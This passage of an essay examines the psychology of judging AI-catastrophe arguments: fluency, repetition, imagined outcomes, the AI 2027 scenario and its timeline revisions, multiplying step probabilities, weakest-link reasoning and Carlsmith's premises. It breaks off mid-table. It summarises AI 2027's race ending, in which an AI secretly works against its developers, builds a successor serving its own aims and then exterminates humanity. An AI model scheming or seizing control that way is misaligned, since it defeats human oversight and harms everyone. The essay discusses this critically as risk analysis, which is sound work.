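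Fluency often accompanies familiarity, vividness and coherence, but it is distinct from each. Familiarity is the sense of having met a claim before, and a clearly printed sentence about an unknown town is fluent without being familiar. Vividness is concrete detail that calls up an image. A battle between swarms of insect-sized drones is vivid, but many readers will struggle to picture it. Coherence is how well the parts of an account fit together, and a long proof can be coherent but exhausting to read.

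Coherence has the best claim to be evidence, since a story that contradicts itself can't come true. But it is weak evidence, because a competent novelist can write a coherent story about almost anything.

### Clear print and repeated claims

The best-known experiment on legibility and truth is Reber and Schwarz's *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999). In it, 229 undergraduates judged whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Half of the statements were about obscure cities. Some statements appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which were easy to see, and others in paler colours such as yellow or light blue. The students judged the harder-to-see statements true about as often as expected from guessing, and the easy-to-see ones slightly more often.

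The effect was slight, at about 0.13 of a standard deviation. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves, a random score from the higher group beats a random score from the lower group about 54% of the time. Colleen Parks and Jeffrey Toth found an effect of roughly the same size in 2006.

Repetition has a larger effect. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) cite a claim from the 1977 experiment that started this research, that when a man in Malaya goes to jail for drunkenness, his wife goes with him. People who heard it a second time thought it more likely to be true, although they had no new evidence. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. A 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues estimated it at about 0.49 of a standard deviation, which raises the 54% to about 64%. Knowing the correct answer doesn't always prevent the effect. Lisa Fazio and colleagues showed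 in 2015 that repetition made people more willing to accept that Scotsmen wear a pleated skirt called a sari, even when those people could name the kilt on a separate test.

Repetition also makes a claim familiar, so ease of reading can't explain all of the larger effect. Repetition doesn't obviously favour either side in the argument about AI. Anyone who follows the subject has heard many times that AI could kill everyone, and just as often that this is science fiction. The experiments used trivia that participants had little reason to think about. A careful skeptic who has spent a week on Carlsmith's report has much better grounds for an opinion than the colour of the type, so the effect on such a reader is probably smaller still.

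If people believe text more readily when it is easy to read, making it harder to read might make them more careful. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues reported this effect. They gave 40 Princeton students three short problems with tempting wrong answers. Students who read the problems in a faint, cramped font solved 2.45 on average, compared with 1.9 for those who read them in a clear font. Writers on psychology repeated the finding widely, but in 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled 17 studies, including the original, with more than 7,000 participants, and found that the difficult font made no difference. An author who worries about persuading people too easily therefore can't fix the problem by using a font that is hard to read.

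### Imagining an outcome and explaining it

Readers of a scenario imagine an outcome and come to understand how it came about, and both tend to make the outcome seem more likely.

In a study published in 1978, John Carroll tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, he had some people imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the chances of the candidate it had imagined winning higher than the other group did. In a second experiment, students who had imagined a good season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team thought it more likely to be invited to a major bowl game than did students who had imagined a bad season.

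Explaining an event has a similar effect. In a 1977 study by Lee Ross and colleagues, people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have done something, such as killing himself or running for office. They then judged that event more likely, even if they had known all along that it was hypothetical.

Derek Koehler reviewed this literature in 1991 and proposed a common cause. To explain or imagine an outcome, a person has to treat it as true for a while. They interpret the evidence on that assumption, look for more that fits it, and afterwards don't fully return to their earlier view. The effect shrinks if the person also has to explain a different outcome, which suggests that much of the extra confidence comes from not having looked for an alternative.

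Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to imagine. In a 1985 study, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about a disease, "hyposcenia-B", that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that are easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles. Others read about symptoms that are harder to imagine, such as a vague disorientation and an inflamed liver. Students who tried to imagine the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. Trying to imagine the harder symptoms made the disease seem less likely.

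Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so it is harder to imagine than a headache. If Sherman's result carries over, telling a newcomer to "just imagine" AI destroying humanity could make it seem less likely to them, while a well-told story could make it seem more likely by supplying the details they would otherwise have to imagine.

In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied how absorption in a story relates to readers' beliefs. They called this absorption transportation and defined it as a combination of attention, feeling and mental imagery. In their main experiments, people read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with beliefs the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. In one experiment, 69 participants circled anything in a story that rang false, and the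 more absorbed readers circled less. Green and Brock took this as a sign that absorption leaves less room for counter-arguing, or thinking up objections while reading.

The direction of cause is uncertain in most of these results, since people who already feared psychiatric patients might have found the story more gripping. The last experiment, with 258 participants, is more convincing because Green and Brock gave some readers instructions that kept them at a distance from the story, and those readers agreed with it less. Across many later studies, stories have had a modest average effect. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Dillard found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that fit it.

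### When ease counts against a claim

People can learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. In two experiments by Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), participants first learned that the statements they found easy tended to be false. They could then apply this rule to statements that were easy to read because of their colour. They found the rule harder to learn when the ease came from repetition, so the link between familiarity and truth may be harder to reverse.

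Readers can also correct for ease or difficulty once they know its source. In a 2007 study, Nathan Novemsky and colleagues asked people to choose between two cordless phones. The share who put off the decision rose from 17% with a clear font to 41% with a difficult one. In a related experiment, warning people that the font might be hard to read removed the effect. Although these people were choosing products rather than judging claims, they were making the same inference about what caused a feeling of ease or difficulty.

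The correction can go too far. In 2004 Daniel Oppenheimer asked people which surnames were more common in the United States. They underestimated how many Americans share a famous name such as Bush, even though names that come to mind easily should seem more common. They knew the name came to mind because it was famous, and they discounted that ease of recall too much.

Readers who notice that a scenario is written like a thriller may overcorrect. They see the pace, the villain and the ticking clock, and conclude that any fear they feel comes from the author's skill. That conclusion is sensible, but it gives them no reason to think the event less likely than they did before reading, because good writing doesn't make an event less likely.

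Green and Brock's results complicate this, because labelling their story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. But the story was about a murder in a shopping mall, which everyone knows can happen. A label probably matters less there than for a story whose events readers have seen only in films.

### *AI 2027* and its "race" ending

The most widely read story of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

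The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. In 2027 the systems surpass human ability altogether, while a Chinese rival trails by a couple of months. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to carry on, and here the story splits in two.

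In the "race" ending they carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's, and people come to depend on that successor for advice, weapons and industrial planning. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their rival systems with a shared one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to care about both countries but cares about neither. By then most diseases have cures and poverty has ended. In mid-2030 the AI secretly infects nearly everyone with engineered diseases, sets them off with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Five years later, human-like creatures that are to people "what corgis are to wolves" sit in offices approving of everything the machines do.

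In the "slowdown" ending, the committee pauses long enough for OpenBrain to switch to a safer design, and humans stay in charge.

Lifland explained the choice of a story in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He thought plenty of people said an AI takeover might happen, but hardly anyone had worked through what it would look like. He also argued that a concrete account gives critics something specific to dispute and is more likely to keep a wide audience reading to the end. The website adds that specific predictions let everyone check later who was right. Alexander, more combatively, wanted readers to decide that the whole thing was wrong and write their own version. Lunt quotes this aim with approval in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, which he wrote because he thought the scenario was far from accurate.

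Lifland said the team worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. Adding a second ending fits Koehler's review, since reading two outcomes should make each less convincing. But both endings share every event up to the committee's vote in late 2027, so the slowdown ending gives readers no alternative to superhuman AI arriving that year.

### The date in the title

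The team's modal year, the single year they thought most likely, was 2027, but this was not their median, the date by which they gave an even chance of arrival. The two can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the rest over later decades. The modal year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030, and the forecaster is 80% sure that it won't happen in 2027.

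Uncertain forecasts of this kind usually have a long tail on the late side, because many things could cause a delay. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the AI Futures Project gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. A story built from the most likely events would leave out all three, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 66%.

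When the team began writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median was also 2027, but it moved to 2028 before publication. Lifland said that moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of work, so the team left it and mentioned the difference in a footnote, which many readers missed. In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the team had postponed its predicted doom. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says these articles exaggerated the change by comparing the old modal year with newer medians and similar figures. The medians below are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as AI better than top human experts at virtually every mental task.

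| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecasts then moved earlier. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly further.

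The largest change came on 10 November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the story. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by then was less than 4%. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

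A reader who dismissed the story in January because its date had "slipped" was therefore reacting to a real but temporary change in the forecasts. The date is also separate from the ending, since superhuman AI could arrive on schedule and harm nobody.

### What each detail costs

A detailed scenario comes true only if every detail does, so a few specific details are enough to make the exact story very unlikely. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will take control from humanity by 2040. The table adds some of the ending's details one at a time, with invented probabilities.

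| Claim | Probability, assuming the claims above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes control by 2040 | 20% | 20% |
| It does so by 2030 | 25% | 5% |
| It then kills everyone | 45% | 2.3% |
| It uses engineered diseases | 50% | 1.1% |
| A chemical spray sets them off | 5% | 0.06% |

The story as written has about one chance in 1,800, while the general outcome has one in five.

Reading the story might also change the 20%, which is reasonable for a newcomer who knew of no path from software to catastrophe. For someone who already knew the path, the story mostly makes it easier to imagine, but the studies of imagination suggest that their estimate may rise anyway.

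The existence of a convincing story is weaker evidence of danger the more easily a good team could have written it if the danger weren't real. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. If such a team would produce an equally convincing story 90% of the time when the danger is serious and 70% of the time when it isn't, a reader who started with a 5% estimate that the danger is serious should raise it to about 6%. Any larger increase has to come from the reasons inside the story.

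### The ending as evidence of implausibility

Critics often quote the last pages. Pinker opens his November 2026 reply to Alexander with the diseases, the spray and the drones, under the heading "Really? Really?", and then turns to his wider case. He also repeats the note about the modal year, adding that the medians were "mercifully" longer.

Marcus had earlier called the AI 2027 scenario a work of fiction made to look like science, with interactive graphs and citations, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He thanked a novelist, Ewan Morrison, for helping him spot its literary techniques, such as switching to politics whenever the story needed a technical breakthrough. He also mentioned the Linda problem as a warning about vivid scenarios. He calculated that if the story depends on eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, the chance of all eight happening is about 4 in 100 billion.

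Marcus offered the 5% as a generous figure and assumed independence for simplicity, but his result depends almost entirely on that assumption. If the first development has a 5% chance and each later one has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is about 0.04%, ten million times higher than his. He also says that a missed step would push the timeline back, in which case some of the probability he counts against the story is the chance that it happens late. And one development he thought unlikely to come on time, AI that truly speeds up AI research, had clearly arrived by November 2026. His main point still holds, since even 0.04% is tiny and nobody should believe the exact story.

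Kokotajlo and his colleagues don't believe it either. On AXRP, Lifland said they had tried to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that they put perhaps a 10% or 20% chance on the particular goals they gave the AI. He also explained why a realistic story needs some strange events. If something very odd has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance of at least one such event over five years is about 84%. A writer who always chose the most likely next step would leave out all these events, and the story would be too tame. Lifland thought the team should perhaps have included more of them, although each would have given critics more to attack.

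He defended the ending by saying that humanity had lost control long before it. In the story, the point of no return comes around the end of 2027, and by 2030 people defer to the AI on everything, so it could get rid of them in many ways, of which the team picked engineered diseases. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources, and said that many of his co-authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the story.

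How much an attack on the ending damages the argument depends on whether the AI had other ways to cause extinction. If it could have used any of a dozen methods, proving the spray impossible barely lowers the probability of extinction. If engineered disease is the only method that could plausibly reach everyone, the same proof removes nearly all of that probability. Pinker's heading appeals to the reader's sense of absurdity, but the spray would seem equally absurd in both cases.

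Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a more useful objection. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that the disease attack is far from certain to work, because a world with such powerful technology would also have far better defences. The same argument applies to other methods of attack. Kokotajlo answered in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the race ending nobody learns how to make AI loyal to people, so the defenders' systems would not be loyal to them either. They therefore disagree about whether some trustworthy AI would exist by 2030, which has little to do with the details of the attack.

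Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* review suggests that people can read the scenario as a forecast or as speculative fiction, and recommends both. Many seem to read it as fiction. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the disease passage and recalls asking a technology critic about extinction fears at a book talk, where the audience laughed at the question. Wennerberg also finds the plain style unconvincing, because researchers who calmly attach percentages to the end of the world don't sound as if they believe it. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, argues that people react to risks they can picture, and a bare 10% gives them nothing to picture. Vivid stories and bare probabilities may therefore both fail to persuade readers.

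Lifland thinks that many readers rightly began to take seriously that powerful AI might come soon, although more of them fixated on the year than he had expected. He was disappointed that so few wrote good scenarios of their own. This is an author's impression of his audience, but Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran a more controlled test in 2025, with 10,800 participants across three experiments, some of whom read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Those headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, and no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. However, the participants read headlines rather than a story, and people can become more concerned about an event without thinking it more probable, so the experiments don't show how a vivid detail like the corgis affected readers' credence.

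## Judging an argument by its weakest step

The chemical spray that Pinker quoted from *AI 2027* is one of the hardest parts of the story to believe. Critics have long attacked arguments at such points, and the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link seems to justify this. Philosophers have turned the saying into a formal rule for weighing arguments. Taken literally, though, the rule gives a long argument a higher score than multiplying the probabilities of its steps would.

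### From Theophrastus to Pollock

Under the weakest-link rule, a conclusion is exactly as well supported as its least supported step. So if one step of a two-step argument is nearly certain and the other is only plausible, the conclusion is only plausible.

Logicians credit the idea to Theophrastus, who took over Aristotle's school in Athens in the fourth century BC. In a Latin maxim that bears his name, the conclusion follows the weaker part. He was writing about necessity rather than evidence. Suppose every human is necessarily an animal, and everything moving in a certain field happens to be human. Aristotle's logic allowed the conclusion that everything moving there is necessarily an animal. Theophrastus accepted only that everything moving there is an animal, because the second premise just happened to be true.

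In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen applied a similar idea to evidence in court. He argued that the multiplication rule doesn't apply to the core of legal proof in the Anglo-American system. In a civil case, for example, a plaintiff might have to show that a driver was careless and that this carelessness caused an injury. Civil courts generally require each point to be more likely than not. If each has a 70% probability and they are independent, the chance that both are true is 49%. A judge who multiplied would find for the driver, even though the plaintiff had proved both points.

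Cohen thought such cases called for a "non-Pascalian" kind of probability, unlike the ordinary kind that Blaise Pascal helped to invent. A claim's grade depends on how many relevant tests it has survived, and two claims asserted together get the grade of the weaker one. A low grade for a claim doesn't imply a high grade for its opposite, because both may be untested. Someone who thinks nobody has properly tested whether AI will cause a catastrophe could therefore give low grades to both "it will" and "it won't", which credences don't allow.

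The philosopher John Pollock includes the rule in a theory of defeasible reasoning, which is reasoning to conclusions that a person should give up if certain new information turns up. In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001), he holds that an argument is only as strong as its least justified premise or its weakest inference, whichever is weaker.

Pollock prefers the minimum to the product mainly because of how people reason. An engineer designing a bridge may calculate the size of a girder from 100 independent measurements. If each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%. If support worked like probability, the engineer could never justifiably rely on the answer, yet engineers rely on such calculations all the time. Pollock concludes that the conclusion of a valid deduction is as justified as its least justified premise,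 however many premises there are. To cover uncertain inferences as well, he rewrites each one as an extra premise of the form "if P, then Q". The rest of the argument is then deductive, so the same rule applies.

Probabilists, who think degrees of support should obey the laws of probability, can explain the bridge differently. Engineers build in safety margins, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the girder may well be strong enough even if several measurements are wrong. "The girder will hold" can then be far more probable than "all 100 measurements are right". If a single bad measurement would bring the bridge down, a 63% chance of at least one would be a strong reason to measure again.

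Lotteries are a harder case for the weakest-link rule. Suppose someone enters 100 separate draws, with a 1% chance of winning each. The rule gives "I will lose all of them" the same strong support as "I will lose the first one", although the chance of winning at least once is 63%. For a single lottery that somebody must win, Pollock answers that the reasons for expecting each ticket to lose conflict with one another, so none of them counts. But a person can lose all 100 separate draws, so that conflict doesn't arise, and it is hard to see what would stop the rule from supporting a conclusion that is probably false.

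### Three rules applied to Carlsmith's credences

Pollock did not intend the minimum as a way of combining credences. On his theory, a probability is a reason to believe something only if it is above 50%. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 would therefore be a reason to deny the premise, and the argument would not support its conclusion. Still, applying the minimum directly to the numbers shows how it differs from multiplying, and from the averaging that many people seem to do when they judge several events together.

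| Credences | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six | 64% | 40% | 5.1% |
| The same, with premise 3 at 65% instead of 40% | 68% | 40% | 8.3% |
| Carlsmith's six and another required step at 95% | 69% | 40% | 4.9% |
| Carlsmith's six and another required step at 30% | 59% | 30% | 1.5% |

Only the product estimates how likely it is that every step holds. Adding a likely step again raises the average. The minimum doesn't have that problem, but it depends only on the lowest number. It stays at 40% when premise 3 becomes much more likely, because premise 5 is still at 40%. It would also be 40% for an argument with a hundred steps at 40% each.

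The product of the steps' probabilities can never be higher than the lowest of them, and the two are equal only when the weakest step is the only one that could fail. So a skeptic who says that Carlsmith's argument is exactly as strong as its weakest link is, taken literally, giving its conclusion about eight times the probability that Carlsmith does.

### When one doubtful step decides the verdict

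People who quote the saying usually mean something harsher. In weakest-link discounting, a reader judges the whole argument by one doubtful step. For example, they may doubt premise 3, stop there, and treat the risk as zero.

Judging an argument by its weakest step can be sensible. If the argument needs that step and the step's probability is close to zero, the argument can't make its conclusion likely, however strong the other steps are. Thorstad gave the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems a probability of 0.1%. With Carlsmith's numbers for the other five premises, the total is about 0.01%, and certainty about those five would raise it only to 0.1%. Anyone who shares Thorstad's view of that premise can reasonably skip the rest.

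A doubtful step lowers the probability of the conclusion much less than a false one does. Lowering premise 3 from 40% to 20% halves Carlsmith's total, from 5.1% to 2.6%. A reader who thinks the premise is probably false should think the conclusion is probably false too, and Carlsmith agrees with both judgments. His 5% already includes a 60% chance that premise 3 is false, so dropping it to zero because the premise is doubtful counts the same doubt twice.

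Discounting also goes wrong when the argument doesn't need the step. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the Republican convention, and Trump won the nomination without one. In other cases, the argument needs the step's result but could reach it another way. Suppose a scenario has an AI system raise money by trading shares, and a reader gives that a 5% chance of working. If trading fails, the system might have a 40% chance of earning the money by selling software instead. The chance that it gets the money is then 5% + 95% × 40%, or 43%. A reader who considered only share trading would underestimate that chance by a factor of more than eight.

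Readers may also doubt a step simply because they have never seen anything like it. They can test this by looking for a way the step would fail. If they can't find one, they may be reacting only to its novelty. New ideas deserve some caution because critics have had less time to find the flaws, but novelty is seldom a good reason to give a step a probability near zero.

Pollock distinguishes objections that give a reason to think a claim is false from objections that only show that the evidence for it doesn't support it. If a wall looks red and someone learns that a red light is shining on it, they lose their reason for calling the wall red, but they haven't learned that it is some other colour. Thorstad's criticism of the theorems about power-seeking is of the second kind. If it succeeds, people who relied on the theorems should return to whatever credence their other evidence supports.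 That credence might be low, but the failure of the theorems doesn't reduce it to zero.

Pollock once held that a counterargument either defeated an argument or had no effect on it. By 2001 he had decided that a counterargument too weak to defeat an argument could still reduce the support for its conclusion.

Harsh discounting is easier to justify when a bad step is evidence that its author is unreliable. If someone has confidently defended a claim that the reader knows to be false, the reader should probably put less trust in the steps they can't check. Cutting the probabilities of five other steps by a tenth each would lower the total probability by a further 41%, which is a large reduction but still leaves it well above zero.

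### Irrelevant and weak evidence

Experiments suggest that poor evidence can weaken the effect of good evidence presented with it. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley described one form of this, the dilution effect, in 1981. People in their study made confident predictions about a student's grades when they knew that he studied 3 hours a week, or 31. Their predictions moved towards the average when they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants he kept.

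Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found the same pattern with 160 undergraduates, who knew that the average grade was about 3.0. Some learned only how many hours a student called Robert studied, and their predictions of his grade were on average 0.58 points away from 3.0. Others also read irrelevant facts, such as that he played tennis a few times a month, and their predictions were on average 0.32 points away. Among other participants, who expected to explain their reasoning in a recorded interview afterwards, the irrelevant facts reduced the distance from 0.62 to 0.11.

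Expecting an interview seems to have made people work harder to find meaning in irrelevant facts. One person inferred from Robert's cheerfulness that he was superficial and therefore got poor grades. If the same thing happens with arguments about AI, a careful skeptic who expects to defend a verdict in public may give irrelevant details more weight than a casual reader does.

The evidence for dilution is mixed. *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (Highhouse, Freier and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered grade-prediction experiment with 796 people that did not reproduce the basic effect. Tetlock and Boettger had only ten people in each condition, so the larger study deserves more weight for predictions about grades. But *The moral dilution effect* (2025) reports four studies, with 2,535 people in total, in which irrelevant details made judgments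 of both good and bad characters less extreme.

The choice of details may explain some of the disagreement. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that irrelevant facts affect predictions about a person by changing how well the person seems to fit a type. Facts that clash with people's picture of a lazy student would weaken the prediction of bad grades, while facts that fit it could leave the prediction unchanged or strengthen it.

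In 2011 Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported that weak evidence for a claim can make people believe it less, which they called the weak evidence effect. In one of their experiments, people estimated the chance that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric in 2025 (Brown University, 2011). Those who first read that the Senate had passed a bill with a $250 tax credit for buying a hybrid gave lower estimates than those who hadn't read about it. Yet others who considered the credit by itself thought it made the outcome more likely.

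One question in NHPR's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (2013) was whether the Republicans would win control of the House of Representatives in 2010. People who read that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate in Colorado rated the chance at 56.3 out of 100 on average, while those who read nothing rated it at 64.8. People who had seen weak evidence for an outcome were also less willing to give up a certain $10 for a gamble that paid $30 if the outcome happened.

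Fernbach and colleagues think people focus on a suggested cause and neglect others, while people given no cause think of a more convincing one themselves. Some readers in an online discussion, *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, thought the participants might have been reasoning well, because a person who argues for a claim usually offers their best evidence, so if it is weak, there is probably nothing better. Fernbach and colleagues had used their second experiment to rule out this explanation.

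A later experiment supports the readers' explanation, at least where people know that the speaker wants to persuade them. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, had 723 people judge whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, had an average length above or below 5 inches. A contestant who wanted a particular answer could see all five and chose one to reveal. A 6-inch stick is, by itself, weak evidence for "above". But if a contestant who wanted the answer "above" chose it because it was the longest, the other four are no longer than 6 inches, and the average is probably below 5.

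Participants had already said which stick they thought a contestant would choose to show, and about two-thirds expected the one that gave the strongest evidence. When they saw weak evidence instead, their average answer moved away from the contestant's side, to 34.7 on a scale where 50 meant undecided. The average for everyone else was 50.1. Barnett and colleagues didn't assign people to these groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they were thinking.

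A single flimsy scenario of AI catastrophe may therefore backfire, much as a list of odd examples can. Critics can exploit this effect. Sloman suggested that one way to undermine an opposing position is to emphasise its weakest argument. But a weak example chosen by a critic is very weak evidence that no better one exists, because the critic had good reason to choose a bad one.

Neither the dilution experiments nor those on weak evidence tested weakest-link discounting directly. Participants judged pieces of evidence that didn't depend on one another, so they could ignore a useless piece and keep the rest. A direct test would give them an argument in which every step is required, make one step doubtful, and check whether belief in the conclusion fell by more than it should. The existing results make it plausible that people penalize a long argument too much for one weak step, but they can't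 show how often this happens. The research on averaging suggests the opposite, since a person who averages the steps will let strong ones make up for a weak one.

### Chains and cables

The damage a bad premise does also depends on how the premises fit together. Argumentation theorists, who study how people reason in ordinary language, distinguish linked arguments from convergent ones. In a linked argument, the premises support the conclusion only in combination. For example, "the last train leaves at ten" and "it is now half past ten" together show that a traveller has missed the last train. In a convergent argument, each premise gives some support by itself. Wet pavements, open umbrellas and a gloomy forecast are separate reasons to think that it has been raining. A reader can tell which kind an argument is by supposing that one premise is false and seeing how much support remains.

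The American philosopher Charles Peirce drew a similar contrast in 1868 while criticising Descartes. He wanted philosophers to replace chains of reasoning with something more like "a cable whose fibers may be ever so slender", as long as the fibres are numerous and closely connected.

Several weak pieces of evidence can together make a strong case if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with a 5% credence in a claim, or odds of 1 to 19. They then find five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Each piece doubles the odds, so the five together make them 32 to 19, a credence of 63%. If one piece turns out to be worthless, the other four still support a credence of 46%. But if all five came from the same source, they might be worth no more than one piece, which would raise the credence only to about 10%.

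On Pollock's theory, two separate arguments for a conclusion support it only as well as the stronger one does. One of his examples is hearing from two people that a president has been assassinated. Two reports are usually better than one, but in a community where people confirm each other's statements mainly when they are lying, the second report would make the story less believable. Pollock thinks the listener is really relying on a single new reason, which is how often a statement is true when two people make it. A probabilist can agree that the second report's effect depends on how the two reports are related, and still hold that two independent reports support the story better than one.

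Carlsmith's argument is linked, meaning that its conclusion depends on every premise. If nobody can build APS systems, it doesn't matter how strong the incentives to build them would be. MIRI's claim that an AI able to do science would quickly outperform people has convergent support, because each advantage that MIRI lists would be enough by itself.

The claim that agents with many different goals would seek power also has convergent support. The theorems that Thorstad criticises support it, and so does the ordinary observation that money and influence help with almost any project. But Carlsmith's linked argument needs something like this claim, so refuting the claim would weaken the argument far more than refuting the theorems would. A critic who refutes the theorems and considers the whole matter settled has mistaken one support for the claim for a step that the argument needs.

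Proponents can make the reverse mistake by gathering more evidence for the steps that are easiest to defend. Many strong reasons to expect APS systems by 2070 might raise the probability of Carlsmith's first premise from 65% to nearly 100%. The overall probability would then rise only from about 5% to about 8%, because the evidence would not make the more doubtful steps any more likely.

### What makes a slippery slope convincing

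Research on slippery slope arguments comes closer to testing how people judge chains of reasoning. Such an argument opposes a fairly harmless proposal because accepting it would lead people to accept something worse. For example, someone might oppose legalizing cannabis because it would soften attitudes to harder drugs, and cocaine might become legal next. Textbooks often list the slippery slope as a fallacy.

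Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, asked 60 psychology students at Cardiff University to rate how convincing four slippery slope arguments were, from 0 to 10. One opposed legalising voluntary euthanasia because it would lead to "medical murder". In one version, students read that doctors would find it difficult to write clear guidelines, which made the slide look likely. In another, they read that the idea of voluntary euthanasia didn't worry most hospital patients. Corner and colleagues also varied how bad the predicted outcome was. Students found the arguments more convincing when the slide was more likely and when the outcome was worse.

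Both responses are reasonable, because each argument recommended a decision. But a worse outcome doesn't make the slide any more likely. Someone who calls an argument about human extinction "convincing" may mean that its steps are probable, or only that the stakes justify precautions, so such ratings are a poor substitute for credences.

Corner and colleagues suspected that people might move from accepting one case to accepting the next because a borderline case, once accepted, stretches the category. In a second experiment, students read about an invented dispute in Finland over which areas deserved protection for their natural beauty, which depended on having an unusually high number of large animal species. One undecided area had 179 species. When students learned that an area with 194 species had already qualified, 11 out of 15 wanted to protect the undecided area too. When the qualifying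 area had 218 species, none of the 15 did.

Other students read the same figures in a slippery slope argument, which warned that protecting the first area would lead to protecting the second. They rated the argument 4 on average when the first area had 194 species, and 2.6 when it had 218. The argument was more persuasive in the version where people were in fact more likely to extend protection from the first area to the second.

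*And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025) reports that in further experiments by Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), people's endorsement of a slippery slope argument depended on how probable they thought its steps were, and on how far the first action and the final outcome seemed to belong to the same category. This counts against the idea that people dismiss such arguments just for having several steps. The experiments don't show whether one bad step in a long sequence leads people to discount the rest too heavily.

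When a slide depends on people stretching a category, the resemblance between its beginning and end is good evidence of how likely it is. Some steps in an argument about AI may work this way. A company that lets an AI system approve small payments may come to see larger ones as similar, and eventually hand over whole budgets. But whether people could regain control of a system that was working against them depends on what they and the system can do, not on how anyone classifies the situation. Most of Carlsmith's premises don't depend on human disempowerment resembling a product launch, so the difference between the two is not a good reason to reject his conclusion.

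## Which steps AI skeptics reject, and what has changed their minds

Much of the research on how people judge chains of claims used marbles, medical cases or invented disputes. But a few studies have asked forecasters and AI researchers about AI catastrophe itself, sometimes one step at a time. The skeptical forecasters in these studies mostly expect very capable AI this century, but they doubt that it would permanently take control from humanity or kill nearly everyone.

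### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

In May 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, collected superforecasters' estimates for Carlsmith's six premises. The survey closely resembled the one Carlsmith's earlier reviewers had answered, but added a question about the multiple-stage fallacy.

| Premise (by 2070) | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Carlsmith, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 80% | 65% |
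| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 90% | 80% |
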